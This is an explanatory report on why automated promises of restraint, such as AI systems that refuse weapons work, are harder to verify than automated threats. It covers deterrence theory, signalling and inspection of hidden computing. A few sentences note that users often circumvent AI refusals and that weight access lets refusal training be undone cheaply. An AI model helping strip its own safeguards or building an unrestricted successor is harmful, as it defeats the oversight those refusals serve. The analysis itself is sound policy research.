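# Why proving restraint is harder than proving a threat in automated commitments

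## Threats, promises of restraint and commitments held by machines

An automated commitment is a pledge that a machine carries out in place of the people who made the pledge. A state might build one machine that will strike back if a rival attacks, and another that will never strike first. This report explains why the state would find it harder to prove the second commitment to that rival.

Strategists worked out most of the ideas behind this question in the 1950s and 1960s, with tripwires and buried bombs in mind. AI has revived interest in it. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) considers what happens to deterrence when states delegate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, to AI agents. She expects this to strengthen threats and weaken reassurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell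 and Guest (2026) start from the worry that if the United States seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, its rivals might attack to prevent it, unless Washington could convince them that it would not use the lead to threaten their survival.

### What the words mean

A commitment is a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. Patell and Guest call it credible when adversaries believe the state will uphold it. Game theorists also require this belief to rest on the fact that keeping the pledge will be the rational choice when the time comes. In practice, belief comes in degrees, and a commitment is credible once the other side believes it strongly enough to change its behavior.

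In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used a simple calculation to show that a threatener can leave punishment partly to chance. In his example, a rival gains 1 by crossing a line unpunished, gets 0 by staying back, and loses X if punished. If the probability of punishment is π, crossing is worth (1 − π) − πX, so the rival does better to stay back once π exceeds 1/(1 + X). If the punishment is nine times as large as the gain, any probability above 10 per cent is enough to deter the rival. The same calculation applies when the rival doubts the threat, so a big enough threat can work even on someone who thinks it is probably a bluff. Patell and Guest make a related point about restraint, that rivals need not be certain of American intentions, only confident enough to stay short of preventive war.

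A threat is a commitment to harm another party if it does, or fails to do, a stated thing. Schelling reserves the word for cases where the threatener would plainly prefer not to follow through. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot. If he says he will call the police, he is only giving a warning, because he would call them anyway. An assurance is a statement or act meant to convince another party that it will not be harmed, often on condition that it complies with a demand.

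A restraint commitment is a commitment not to use a harmful capability, either at all or unless a stated condition is met. A machine committed to never striking first holds a conditional one. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an irresistible surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it unilaterally, "if there is any possible way to do so", because its enemy might otherwise strike in desperation while it still could. Patell and Guest are in effect asking whether such a way exists when the weapon is AI.

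### The assurance inside a threat

A threat cannot work without an assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot". This deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The effect is worse between states, because a government that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to attack first.

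A small game in Schelling's 1960 book illustrates this with numbers. Schelling left the choices abstract, but here they represent moves in a border confrontation.

| | Defender holds fire | Defender strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival crosses the line** | rival 5, defender 2 | rival 1, defender 1 |
| **Rival stays back** | rival 4, defender 4 | rival 0, defender 5 |

The rival moves first. With no commitments on either side, it crosses, because the defender would then rather hold fire (2) than strike (1). If the defender commits only to striking when the rival crosses, the rival gets 1 by crossing and 0 by staying back, because the defender would rather strike a rival that has stayed back (5) than leave it alone (4). The rival therefore still crosses, and the defender has to strike and ends with 1, less than the 2 it would get without the threat. The rival stays back only if the defender also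 commits to holding fire when it does, because it then gets 4 by staying back and 1 by crossing.

Ordinary deterrence includes a promise not to shoot if the rival stays back. People overlook this promise because, as Schelling points out, each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms it a little more. Demands that the other side do something, which he calls compellence, have no such record behind them. A government told to pull back a mile cannot know whether a demand for a second mile will follow.

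Delegation to a machine affects both the threat to punish and the promise of restraint. Lonergan argues that autonomy may make the punishment more believable, provided that the state can signal it. Autonomy may also ruin the reassurance if the state cannot easily take back a decision it has handed to an AI agent, or if the rival is unsure whether it can. A machine that strikes back must therefore also leave a well-behaved rival alone.

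### Why hand the decision to a machine

The reason for a costly threat disappears when the time comes to carry it out. Once a rival has attacked, deterrence has failed, and retaliation adds to the destruction without undoing any of it. The rival can foresee this and may doubt the threat. Schelling observes that the threatener still has an incentive to bind itself in advance, because the threat is meant to prevent the attack and, if it succeeds, never has to be carried out.

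Promises lose credibility in the same way. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both know that the prisoner will have every reason to talk once free, and they may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding without finding one. A state that forswears a first strike is in the prisoner's position if a crisis later makes striking first look attractive. Promises differ from threats in that the maker has to carry them out when they succeed rather than when they fail. The owner of a retaliation machine therefore hopes it will never have to act, but a restraint machine imposes a loss on its owner whenever it blocks something the owner has come to want.

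The standard illustration of binding oneself is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve is humiliated, but if neither swerves, both may die. An article in the *New Statesman* recalls that game theorists expected both to swerve, because humiliation is preferable to death. But each driver would rather the other swerved, so one of them pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view. The other driver no longer has to guess whether the first will swerve, and can only choose whether to get out of the way. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law to describe this position, saying that the other driver has the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision.

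Throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken works only if you do it first and the other driver sees it. If both drivers do it at once, neither can swerve. Schelling describes the same problem in bargaining by letter, where two bargainers each post a binding final offer before the other's arrives and are stuck with positions that cannot both be met.

Giving up an option can also secure a promise. In another of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

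A state can commit itself without destroying anything by passing the decision to an agent whose instructions are hard to change. A Norwegian directive of 1949, for example, told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling, who cites the directive, thinks its main purpose was discipline and morale, but he saw that it might also deter. The attraction of a machine running a fixed rule is that, unlike an officer, it cannot reconsider.

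### The parts of an automated commitment

The clearest example of a machine that holds a threat is a deliberately exaggerated one. In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), *Air Force Magazine*'s reprint of the passage, places the device thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device. Kahn used the example to show readers where a common way of thinking about deterrence led, and did not want anyone to build the device.

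Any automated commitment has the same parts. Sensors observe the world. The trigger is the observed condition that makes the machine act, which in Kahn's machine is the five explosions. A rule connects the trigger to a response, and the means of action (the buried device) delivers it. The last part, which Kahn's machine lacks, is an override, meaning any way for the owner to stop, change or bypass the system.

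A restraint machine limits what its owner can do. It could be a lock on a missile force. The sensors look for signs of an enemy attack, the trigger is a launch order that arrives when there are no such signs, and the rule is to keep the missiles locked. Patell and Guest discuss a software version, an AI system that would reliably refuse to help design certain weapons even if its operators asked.

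Schelling advises making the trigger for a threat a visible act, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and leaving as little as possible to judgment. A law may have to punish carrying weapons, for example, because their intended use is invisible. If the trigger is vague, both sides will have an interest in agreeing that nobody has quite set it off when the time comes to carry out the threat. Simple machines are well suited to clear triggers. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, the researcher Anni Leskelä grants that a simple mechanism can be unambiguous to outsiders, but doubts that it could represent most of the agreements worth making. An AI system could apply a subtler rule, but the rival would then have to guess how the system will interpret the situation.

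Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, reproduces Kahn's list of six desirable properties of a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable, because a human override adds control but makes the response less certain. Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine chiefly because it left no room for human intervention if deterrence failed, and he mentioned coding errors as a serious technical matter. False alarms are also a danger, and Leskelä notes that odd weather has led to mistaken near-launches. An override guards against such failures, but it also gives the rival a reason to think that the machine will never fire. On a machine meant to guarantee restraint, an override would instead allow the state to launch a first strike. Without one, the state could not use its weapons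 even in an emergency that the designers failed to foresee.

### What a rival will ask

Faced with either machine, a rival has three things to find out.

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any rockets able to reach Washington at the time. A state can announce an automatic system without having one, so its adversary needs to see evidence that the system exists, just as a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel has to do it where the other driver can see.

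Whether Kahn's computer would act as stated depended on its wiring and code. Modern AI is harder to vouch for, so a state could describe its machine honestly and still be wrong about what it will do. Lonergan calls generative models something of a black box, whose outputs even their engineers struggle to explain. Patell and Guest regard reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, since users have often got AI systems to do what developers tried to prevent.

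The owner of a commitment machine may be able to get round it. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house, but who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can try to undo this commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Leskelä has the same suspicion of machines. However solid the device looks, the intelligent agent who set it up is still there and may have arranged its surroundings to allow a way out. The owner of a retaliation machine would need a way to stop it, while the owner of a restraint machine could look for a way to unlock it or for another weapon to use.

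There are four positions on whether machines can prove threats more easily than promises of restraint. The first is that threats have a logical advantage, because one visible system with a trigger can prove a threat, whereas proving restraint requires showing that no other system and no override exists. The second also favours threats, but because of incentives. An aggressive state benefits from passing as a restrained one, so its rivals discount its promises, a difficulty related to what scholars call the assurance dilemma. Sceptics reply that automated threats are just as hard to prove, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a system such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, reportedly built for automatic nuclear retaliation, would really fire without its owner's consent. Leskelä suggests that promises may even be easier to prove, because the party that would benefit from a promise will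 help to check it, while the target of a threat would rather not listen.

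## The argument from logic: one system proves a threat, but restraint covers every system

The simplest argument that threats are easier to prove than restraint rests on the difference between claiming that something exists and claiming that it doesn't. A threat to retaliate is true if the state has at least one system that will punish the rival for crossing the line, even if all its other systems are broken or imaginary. A promise never to attack is true only if none of the state's systems will attack, including any that the rival has never heard of.

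### At least one, or none

Let s be any system the state might have. Let P(s) mean that s will punish the rival if it crosses the line, and let A(s) mean that s will attack the rival even if it stays back. The threat is ∃s P(s), meaning that at least one system will punish. The restraint commitment is ∀s ¬A(s), meaning that every system will refrain from attacking.

Suppose the state lets foreign inspectors examine one machine. If they confirm that it will punish, they have proved the threat. Confirming that it will not attack does not prove restraint, because the state may have other machines that could. Restraint is also easier to disprove. A single hidden launcher is enough to refute the promise, whereas a faulty retaliation machine does not disprove the threat as long as another one works.

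Extra machines therefore make a threat more reliable and a promise of restraint less so. Imagine a state with ten machines, each of which has an independent 90 per cent chance of behaving as announced. If they are retaliation machines, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are restraint machines, the chance that all ten hold their fire is only about 35 per cent. Machines that share the same code would tend to fail together, which narrows the gap. If all ten always succeed or fail together, each commitment has a 90 per cent chance of holding.

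Secrecy can also strengthen a threat, because a rival that suspects a second retaliation machine has one more reason to stay back. But it can make a promise of restraint harder to trust, since the rival may suspect a second strike force.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this problem the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims, meaning claims that something does not exist or has not happened. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it. In a footnote they add that the established way to prove you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. No single event could prove that a country has none, so it may have to provide a great deal of evidence of many kinds to be believed. A government can give a convincing account of what one research team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden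 work. Publishing its laws, and even prosecuting people under them, does not show that the government isn't secretly breaking them.

The nuclear example makes threats look slightly easier to prove than they are. A test explosion proves that the weapon exists, but not that the trigger works or that nobody can call off the response. Still, the owner of a retaliation machine can prove its threat using one machine of its own choosing, while a state promising restraint has to account for every system it has.

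### Known systems and unknown ones

Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to the United States. Suppose Washington guaranteed that its AI systems could not, or would not, help to destroy a rival state. The rival would have to believe that the guarantee is true of every highly capable American system it knows about, and that no others exist. Patell and Guest consider both claims hard to verify. The technology for checking known systems is immature, and American developers would want to keep much of their work secret. Ruling out unknown systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware throughout the United States.

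This division comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which breaks the job of checking rules on large-scale AI into smaller tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on computers the state has declared or on ones it has hidden. Not every rule requires all of these checks. If a rule requires a company to carry out a certain computation, inspectors only need to confirm that it did so. If a rule bans everyone from carrying out a certain computation, they also have to account for what all the other large computers were doing.

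Baker and colleagues also point out that a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest one, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations on declared computers but only 30 per cent of those on hidden ones, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30 per cent, and examining the declared computers more closely would not raise it.

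Much of the engineering nevertheless concerns declared machines, since these are available to work on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, examines how a computing cluster's operator could prove that it ran no undeclared work on that cluster, and explicitly excludes undeclared clusters from its scope. This is a sensible way to divide the research, but a rival would need proof about both declared and undeclared clusters.

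Suppose a child who wants a video game promises not to play it during exam week. Parent and child lock the game and the console in a safe with a time-delay lock. The parent can test the lock and the timer, and can then be fairly sure that the safe will stay shut until the exams are over. But the child could still play at a friend's house or buy another copy, and the parent cannot find out whether he does by examining the safe more carefully. By contrast, the child could prove that he is able to play that week by switching on just one console.

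A promise of restraint that covers every AI system has to include altered copies, successors and the inventions that AI contributes to, as well as the systems that exist today. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The United States might therefore have to show that nobody has altered a model since inspectors tested it. A model that refuses to design weapons might also help to build a successor that does not refuse. Or it might contribute to ordinary scientific research, which the military could then use to develop a weapon without AI.

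### How much belief is enough

Neither commitment needs complete proof. How much belief each one needs depends on what the rival could gain or lose.

A simplified form of Schelling's calculation is enough to analyse the threat. If a rival gains 1 by crossing the line, whether or not the state punishes it, and loses 100 if the state does, crossing stops being worthwhile once the rival puts the probability of punishment above 1 per cent.

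Now suppose the same rival fears that the state has a hidden system that could attack it and cause a loss of 100. The rival can protect itself, perhaps by dispersing its forces, at a loss of 5. If it puts the probability of an attack at q, its average loss from going unprotected is 100q, so protection is worthwhile whenever q is above 5 per cent. The promise of restraint therefore changes the rival's behavior only if it makes the rival more than 95 per cent confident that no attack will come, whereas 1 per cent confidence in the threat was enough.

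Lopsided figures like these have a well-known Cold War precedent. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, had a rule of thumb that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Soviet Union, but 95 per cent to reassure America's allies (Santoro and Glosserman, *Healey is Wrong*, 2016). His rule shows that two audiences can need very different amounts of confidence in the same commitment. It is not direct evidence about restraint, because the allies were judging a threat that Washington had made on their behalf, not an enemy's promise to leave them alone.

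The gap depends on three quantities: the rival's gain from crossing (G), its cost of protecting itself (C), and its loss from being hit (L), which for simplicity is the same in both cases. The threat works once the rival's belief in it is above G/L, and the promise works once the rival's belief in it is above 1 − C/L. The promise therefore needs more belief than the threat whenever G + C is less than L. The following table keeps L at 100 and varies G and C.

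| Gain from crossing | Cost of protection | Belief needed in the threat | Belief needed in the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 60 | 5 | 60% | 95% |
| 60 | 50 | 60% | 50% |

Logic alone, then, does not make the thresholds unequal. A rival that gains 60 by crossing must be 60 per cent sure of the threat before it will stay back. (In Schelling's version of the calculation, a punished rival also loses its gain, so the figure would be 37.5 per cent.) Santoro and Glosserman reject Healey's rule for the present day on similar grounds. They argued in 2016 that the allies already trusted American commitments, and that the harder task was to deter North Korea, China and Russia, which were willing to take risks because they believed they had more at stake than Washington did.

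The bottom row of the table matters for AI because Patell and Guest worry that a rival would protect itself by starting a preventive war against the United States, which would be extremely expensive. If the war would cost the rival 50, it makes sense only when the rival puts the danger above 50 per cent. The rival may well start below that, because it might doubt that AI can give any country an overwhelming lead, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If it gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it puts the danger at 12.5 per cent before the United States has promised anything. That is too low to justify a war, but the rival would still take ordinary precautions costing 5. A modest promise of restraint might therefore prevent a war without stopping an arms build-up.

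Nobody outside the rival's government can observe these numbers directly. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described a similar game between a threatener and a victim. The threat only has to be plausible enough to the victim, but the payoffs and risks are the victim's own estimates, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art. The same applies to reassurance. The 1 per cent and 95 per cent figures show how far apart the thresholds can be, but a real rival's could be much closer together.

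### What a clean inspection leaves

If a 1 per cent chance of the machine firing is enough to deter a rival, the threatener may not need an inspection at all, because a rival that puts the chance at 10 per cent will already stay back. A state promising restraint has to reduce the rival's suspicion, and inspections that find nothing do this only gradually.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state has a hidden system. Inspectors search the country, using methods that find a hidden system 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Among a hundred states in this position, twenty would be hiding a system, and the inspectors would catch sixteen and miss four. The eighty honest states would all pass. Four of the eighty-four clean reports would be wrong, so the chance of a hidden system after a clean report is about 4.8 per cent. That is just low enough for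 the rival in the earlier example, which wanted the chance below 5 per cent.

Another rival might start with a higher suspicion, 40 per cent. Of a hundred such states, forty are hiding a system, and inspectors miss eight of them. The sixty honest states also pass, so 8 of the 68 clean reports are wrong, and the remaining suspicion is about 11.8 per cent. This rival will still pay for protection, even though the inspectors were just as good and again found nothing. If h is the initial suspicion and d is the chance of finding a hidden system, the suspicion that remains after a clean report is h(1 − d)/(1 − hd).

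A second search with the same success rate would lower the figure from 11.8 to about 2.6 per cent if it is independent of the first. Independence is hard to achieve in practice. If the hidden system is inside a mountain and both teams rely on satellite pictures, the second team will miss it for the same reason as the first, and the figure will stay at 11.8 per cent.

Better inspectors would also help. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Inspections at that level would leave the more suspicious rival with a danger of 6.25 per cent, still too high. Inspectors would need a success rate of about 92 per cent to satisfy it in one visit. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a checking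 state might consider sufficient. In this example, that would satisfy a rival whose protection cost 10, but not one whose protection cost 5.

Even a clean inspection leaves the danger at 4.8 per cent, with almost no room for other doubts. If the rival also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the declared machine will attack, the total danger rises to about 5.7 per cent and protection is worth buying again. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a state with nothing to hide will build a hidden system in the year after the inspection, the danger at the end of that year is about 9.5 per cent, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. A retaliation machine can also fall into disrepair, but a threat that needs only 1 per cent belief can still work even when the machine is in poor repair.

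### When absence can be proved

You can prove some negatives, despite the common saying that nobody can. For example, you can prove that there is no car in your garage by opening the door. Harack and colleagues compare verifying a negative claim to proof by exhaustion, in which mathematicians establish a result by checking every possible case. In the inspection formula, an exhaustive search has a success rate of 100 per cent, so a clean result removes all suspicion, however high it was before.

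Restraint is hard to prove because nobody has a complete list of places to look. Suppose inspectors search every site on their list perfectly, but there is a one in ten chance that a hidden system would be somewhere else. Their search is in effect only 90 per cent successful, and the more suspicious rival is back at 6.25 per cent. The list can also grow as technology changes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that large AI training runs on the sea floor are technically feasible, though only under demanding conditions, and that no single method of detection rules them out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that as the facilities that could break an agreement get smaller, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Small facilities look more like ordinary buildings, so inspectors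 have more buildings to check.

Inspectors can prove absence without searching everywhere by accounting for an ingredient that any hidden system would need. If they know how many AI chips exist and what nearly all of them are doing, a hidden system can be no larger than the remaining chips allow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of this in which the owner of a known set of chips would add up records of everything the chips did to show what they did not do. The proof depends on an accurate count of the chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that a state might be making chips in secret. The method also supports only the slightly weaker claim that no hidden system exceeds a certain size, which may be enough for a rival that fears only large systems.

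### Broad threats and narrow promises

The argument from logic depends on the difference between "at least one" and "none", but some threats are claims about "none" and some promises are claims about "at least one". A government that threatens a total embargo claims that none of its companies will trade with the other country, which is as hard to prove as any other claim about everyone. A government that promises to send at least one warship to help an ally can prove it by sending one. The argument applies to automated retaliation and restraint because retaliation usually needs only one working system, whereas a promise never to attack covers every system.

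Showing a rival one system does not prove everything deterrence requires, because a threat also includes an assurance that the rival will not be punished if it stays behind the line, and that assurance covers every system the state has. A visible automated retaliation system can prove that crossing the line will bring punishment, but it cannot prove that the state's other systems will hold back if the rival complies. A long record without attacks can substitute for that proof, but a new kind of weapon has no such record.

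A state can also narrow its promise from "we will never attack you", which covers every system, to "this missile force will not attack you", which covers only one. Inspectors can check the narrower promise in much the same way as they would check a retaliation machine. Its value depends on where the rival thinks the danger lies. Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, with 8 points from the declared missile force and 2 from anything hidden. Proof that the declared force will not attack reduces the chance to 2 per cent, and the rival no longer needs protection. If instead 2 points come from the declared force and 8 from hidden systems, the same proof leaves the chance at 8 per cent, and the rival still needs protection.

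Narrow promises therefore suit weapons that are large, visible and slow to replace. A rival that has counted the missile silos, and knows how long new ones would take to dig, learns a lot from a lock on them. It learns much less from a lock on one copy of a computer program, because the owner could run another copy.

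## The argument from incentives: why rivals doubt restraint more than resolve

The second argument for the asymmetry is about motives. Even if inspectors could search everywhere and found nothing hidden, a rival would still have to guess what the state will want later, since the state could build a new weapon or unlock an old one. Friendly acts reveal little about those intentions because a state that means harm has good reason to appear peaceful, whereas a state that means to fight can show it more easily.

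### What makes a signal believable

A signal, in political science, is an act meant to reveal a state's intentions. It is informative only if a state with different intentions would be less willing to send it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is aggressive, and the state then offers to scrap some missiles. If 90 per cent of peaceful states and 80 per cent of aggressive ones would make the offer, it lowers that chance only to 47 per cent. If just 10 per cent of aggressive states would make it, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

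Scholars speak of costly signals because cost is usually what deters liars. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to be costly only for a dishonest sender.

Yoder compares two uses of signals. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's. In coercive bargaining, it tries to show resolve, meaning its willingness to fight for what it wants. States lie in both cases, as timid ones bluff and predatory ones pose as harmless. Yet most scholars accept that states can demonstrate resolve, while a prominent school holds that reassurance is practically impossible. Yoder attributes this gap to three differences between the two uses.

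### Why resolve is easier to show

Changes in power are one reason rivals doubt restraint more than resolve. A rising state that is still weak has to behave well whatever its aims, because stronger states would otherwise punish it. If its aims are hostile, it also has reason to hide them, since revealing them early would prompt its rival to hold it back while the rival still can. The rival should therefore expect good behavior whether or not the state is hostile. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. American observers could not tell whether China accepted that order or was waiting until it was stronger, and the United States began to hedge against China.

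Rising power makes a state's threats more believable. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger. If it is unwilling to fight today, it does better to give way and wait than to bluff and risk a war before it has grown stronger, so fewer rising states bluff. A declining state may well become less willing to fight later, but its rival gains little by testing that willingness now, because the rival can give way for the moment and bargain again from a stronger position.

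Reassuring a rival also requires sacrifices, even from a sincere state. By contrast, a leader who wants to show resolve can publicly promise to stand firm, knowing that voters or allies will punish a retreat. This punishment is called an audience cost, and a leader who intends to stand firm never faces it. Buying weapons costs money, but a state that expects to use them also benefits from having them.

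Yoder examines the signals that scholars recommend for reassurance and finds that most would also hurt a peaceful sender. A state that cuts its forces is more exposed to third parties. An arms control treaty reassures the rival only if it favours the rival, because an aggressive state would also sign one that favoured itself. Buying only defensive weapons works if outsiders can tell them from offensive ones, but leaves the buyer less secure if offensive weapons are more effective. A peaceful state may even decline to contribute to an international order it likes if a richer state is already supporting it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain found it hard to tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was enjoying one at Britain's expense. Peaceful states that avoid signals that would hurt them are left with ones that aggressive states can easily copy.

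The last difference is that rivals often cannot tell which issue lies behind an act. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. An aggressive state has an incentive to claim the least alarming motive. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany told the Allies it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Friendly acts are ambiguous too, since a state may be cooperating on one issue only because it is busy with another.

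In bargaining, by contrast, a state gains by being honest about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues that matter most to it. This honesty is believable because a state that admits it won't fight over one issue gives up the chance to win that issue by threats. In the 1960s, the United States signaled that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more convincing.

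Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder on balance, though still possible. The evidence is mostly theoretical. Yoder compares the kinds of signal that scholars have described, and grants that how often states use each is an empirical question. The argument also applies only where the rival can protect itself at the sender's expense, for example by starting a preventive war, since otherwise the sender has no reason to reassure it.

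### How a lead in AI makes the problem worse

Patell and Guest consider an extreme change in power, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let the country impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. They describe two obstacles to reassurance, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that evidence from today may not apply once the lead exists. A country that respects its neighbours while they can hit back may treat them differently when they can't. Penalties also lose their force, since a fine that would hurt the United States now might be trivial if AI had made its economy many times larger.

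The type shift problem is that a state can change. Standard models assign each state a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive, but governments change and so do the people in them. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect power to corrupt. In their model, even a rival that is sure the state is restrained today will attack if the state is too likely to turn aggressive. For the rival in the earlier example, which would lose half as much in a preventive war as by being attacked, the limit is a 50 per cent chance of that change.

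Suppose each new American administration has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aggressive, and one aggressive administration is enough to ruin the rival. The rival's chance of ruin is 10 per cent after one change of government, 27 per cent after three and 52 per cent after seven. The rival would therefore need to look seven governments ahead before war made sense. Leaders can also lose their nerve, which weakens threats, but a severe threat can still deter a rival who has considerable doubt that the next leader would carry it out.

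### Why an aggressive state will pay what a restrained one will

Patell and Guest use Quek's (2021) classification of costly signals into four kinds. A state ties its hands when it makes a promise that will be costly to break, such as a public pledge. A sunk cost is one it pays now and never recovers, such as the expense of mobilising troops. An installment cost is one it pays later, whatever it does in the meantime, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. A reducible cost is one it pays now but can recover by keeping its word, like a deposit.

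A numerical example shows why sunk costs fail to demonstrate restraint. Suppose a state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival will attack unless the state sends a convincing signal. War would leave the state 50 worse off. If there is no war, an aggressive state will dominate the rival and gain 100, while a restrained state would gain nothing from domination. The table gives the state's final result if the rival does not attack after seeing the signal.

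| Signal | Restrained state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the rival attacks | −50 | −50 |
| Sunk or installment cost of 40 | −40 | +60 |
| Sunk or installment cost of 60 | −60 | +40 |
| Pledge or deposit that costs 80 if broken | 0 | +20 |
| Pledge or deposit that costs 120 if broken | 0 | 0 |

The restrained state will accept a sunk cost of up to 50, because beyond that it would prefer war. The aggressive state will accept up to 150, because the signal lets it avoid a war and gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that the restrained state would. Only the aggressive state would accept a cost between 50 and 150, so a gesture of peace in that range should worry the rival.

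A state that means its threat gains more from being believed than a state that is bluffing. Suppose a rival will hand over a disputed island to any state that it thinks would fight for it. A resolved state values the island at 100 and expects to come out 40 ahead if it has to fight, so it would spend up to 60 to get the island peacefully. A bluffer values the island at 20 and would back down with nothing if the rival refused, so it would spend no more than 20. Only the resolved state would hold a military exercise that costs 30, so the exercise lets the rival tell the two apart.

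The result for restraint depends on both kinds of state losing equally from a preventive war. If a restrained state would lose 200 but an aggressive one only 50, a sunk cost of 175 would separate them, since the aggressive state would still accept no more than 150. But the restrained state would have to give up nearly as much as it would lose in the war.

Tying hands, by contrast, makes even an aggressive state keep its pledge when the penalty is greater than the gain from domination, as in the bottom row of the table. Both kinds of state make the pledge, so the rival can't tell which one it faces, but it no longer needs to know. In Patell and Guest's model, a pledge exposes an aggressive state only if that state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. For example, such a state might expect to lose 50 by fighting now and 60 by keeping the pledge and letting its rival catch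 up. With a penalty of 170, it would lose 70 by breaking the pledge, so it would refuse to make one.

The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint must be larger than the gain from domination, and Patell and Guest doubt that public pledges can supply one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by withholding cooperation later, but a state that dominated them might not need it. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, such as valuable assets left with a third party, because the state would lose them whether or not anyone was angry. The assets would still have to be worth more than domination.

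### Evidence on power and reputation

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested part of this reasoning in an experiment on the American public. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, because a strong state can more easily carry out its threats and more easily make new demands after the other side has given in. A reputation for restraint, which a state earns by leaving alone those who have complied, should make its assurances more credible, because it suggests limited aims and gives the state something to lose.

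In a March 2018 survey experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans imagined advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China was demanding that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had honoured an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it agreed.

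Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of the assurance by 0.18. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.34 and had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand.

The results imply that, on a scale from 0 to 4, respondents who read that the United States was stronger rated the believability of China's threat at 1.78 on average and its assurance at 1.99. Those who read that China was stronger rated the threat at 2.18 and the assurance at 1.81. Respondents therefore believed the threat more than the assurance only when China was the stronger state. This fits the worry about an AI lead, although the gaps are small and the two questions did not exactly mirror each other.

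The respondents were members of the public, and officials may react more or less strongly. Overall, greater Chinese power made respondents less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment also concerned superiority in one region, and a record of keeping bargains with Vietnam may be little help in predicting what a state would do with power over everyone.

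Reputations also may not outlast the people who earned them. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and signed a series of treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. Cebul and colleagues credit this with delaying an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undid his work.

### The assurance dilemma

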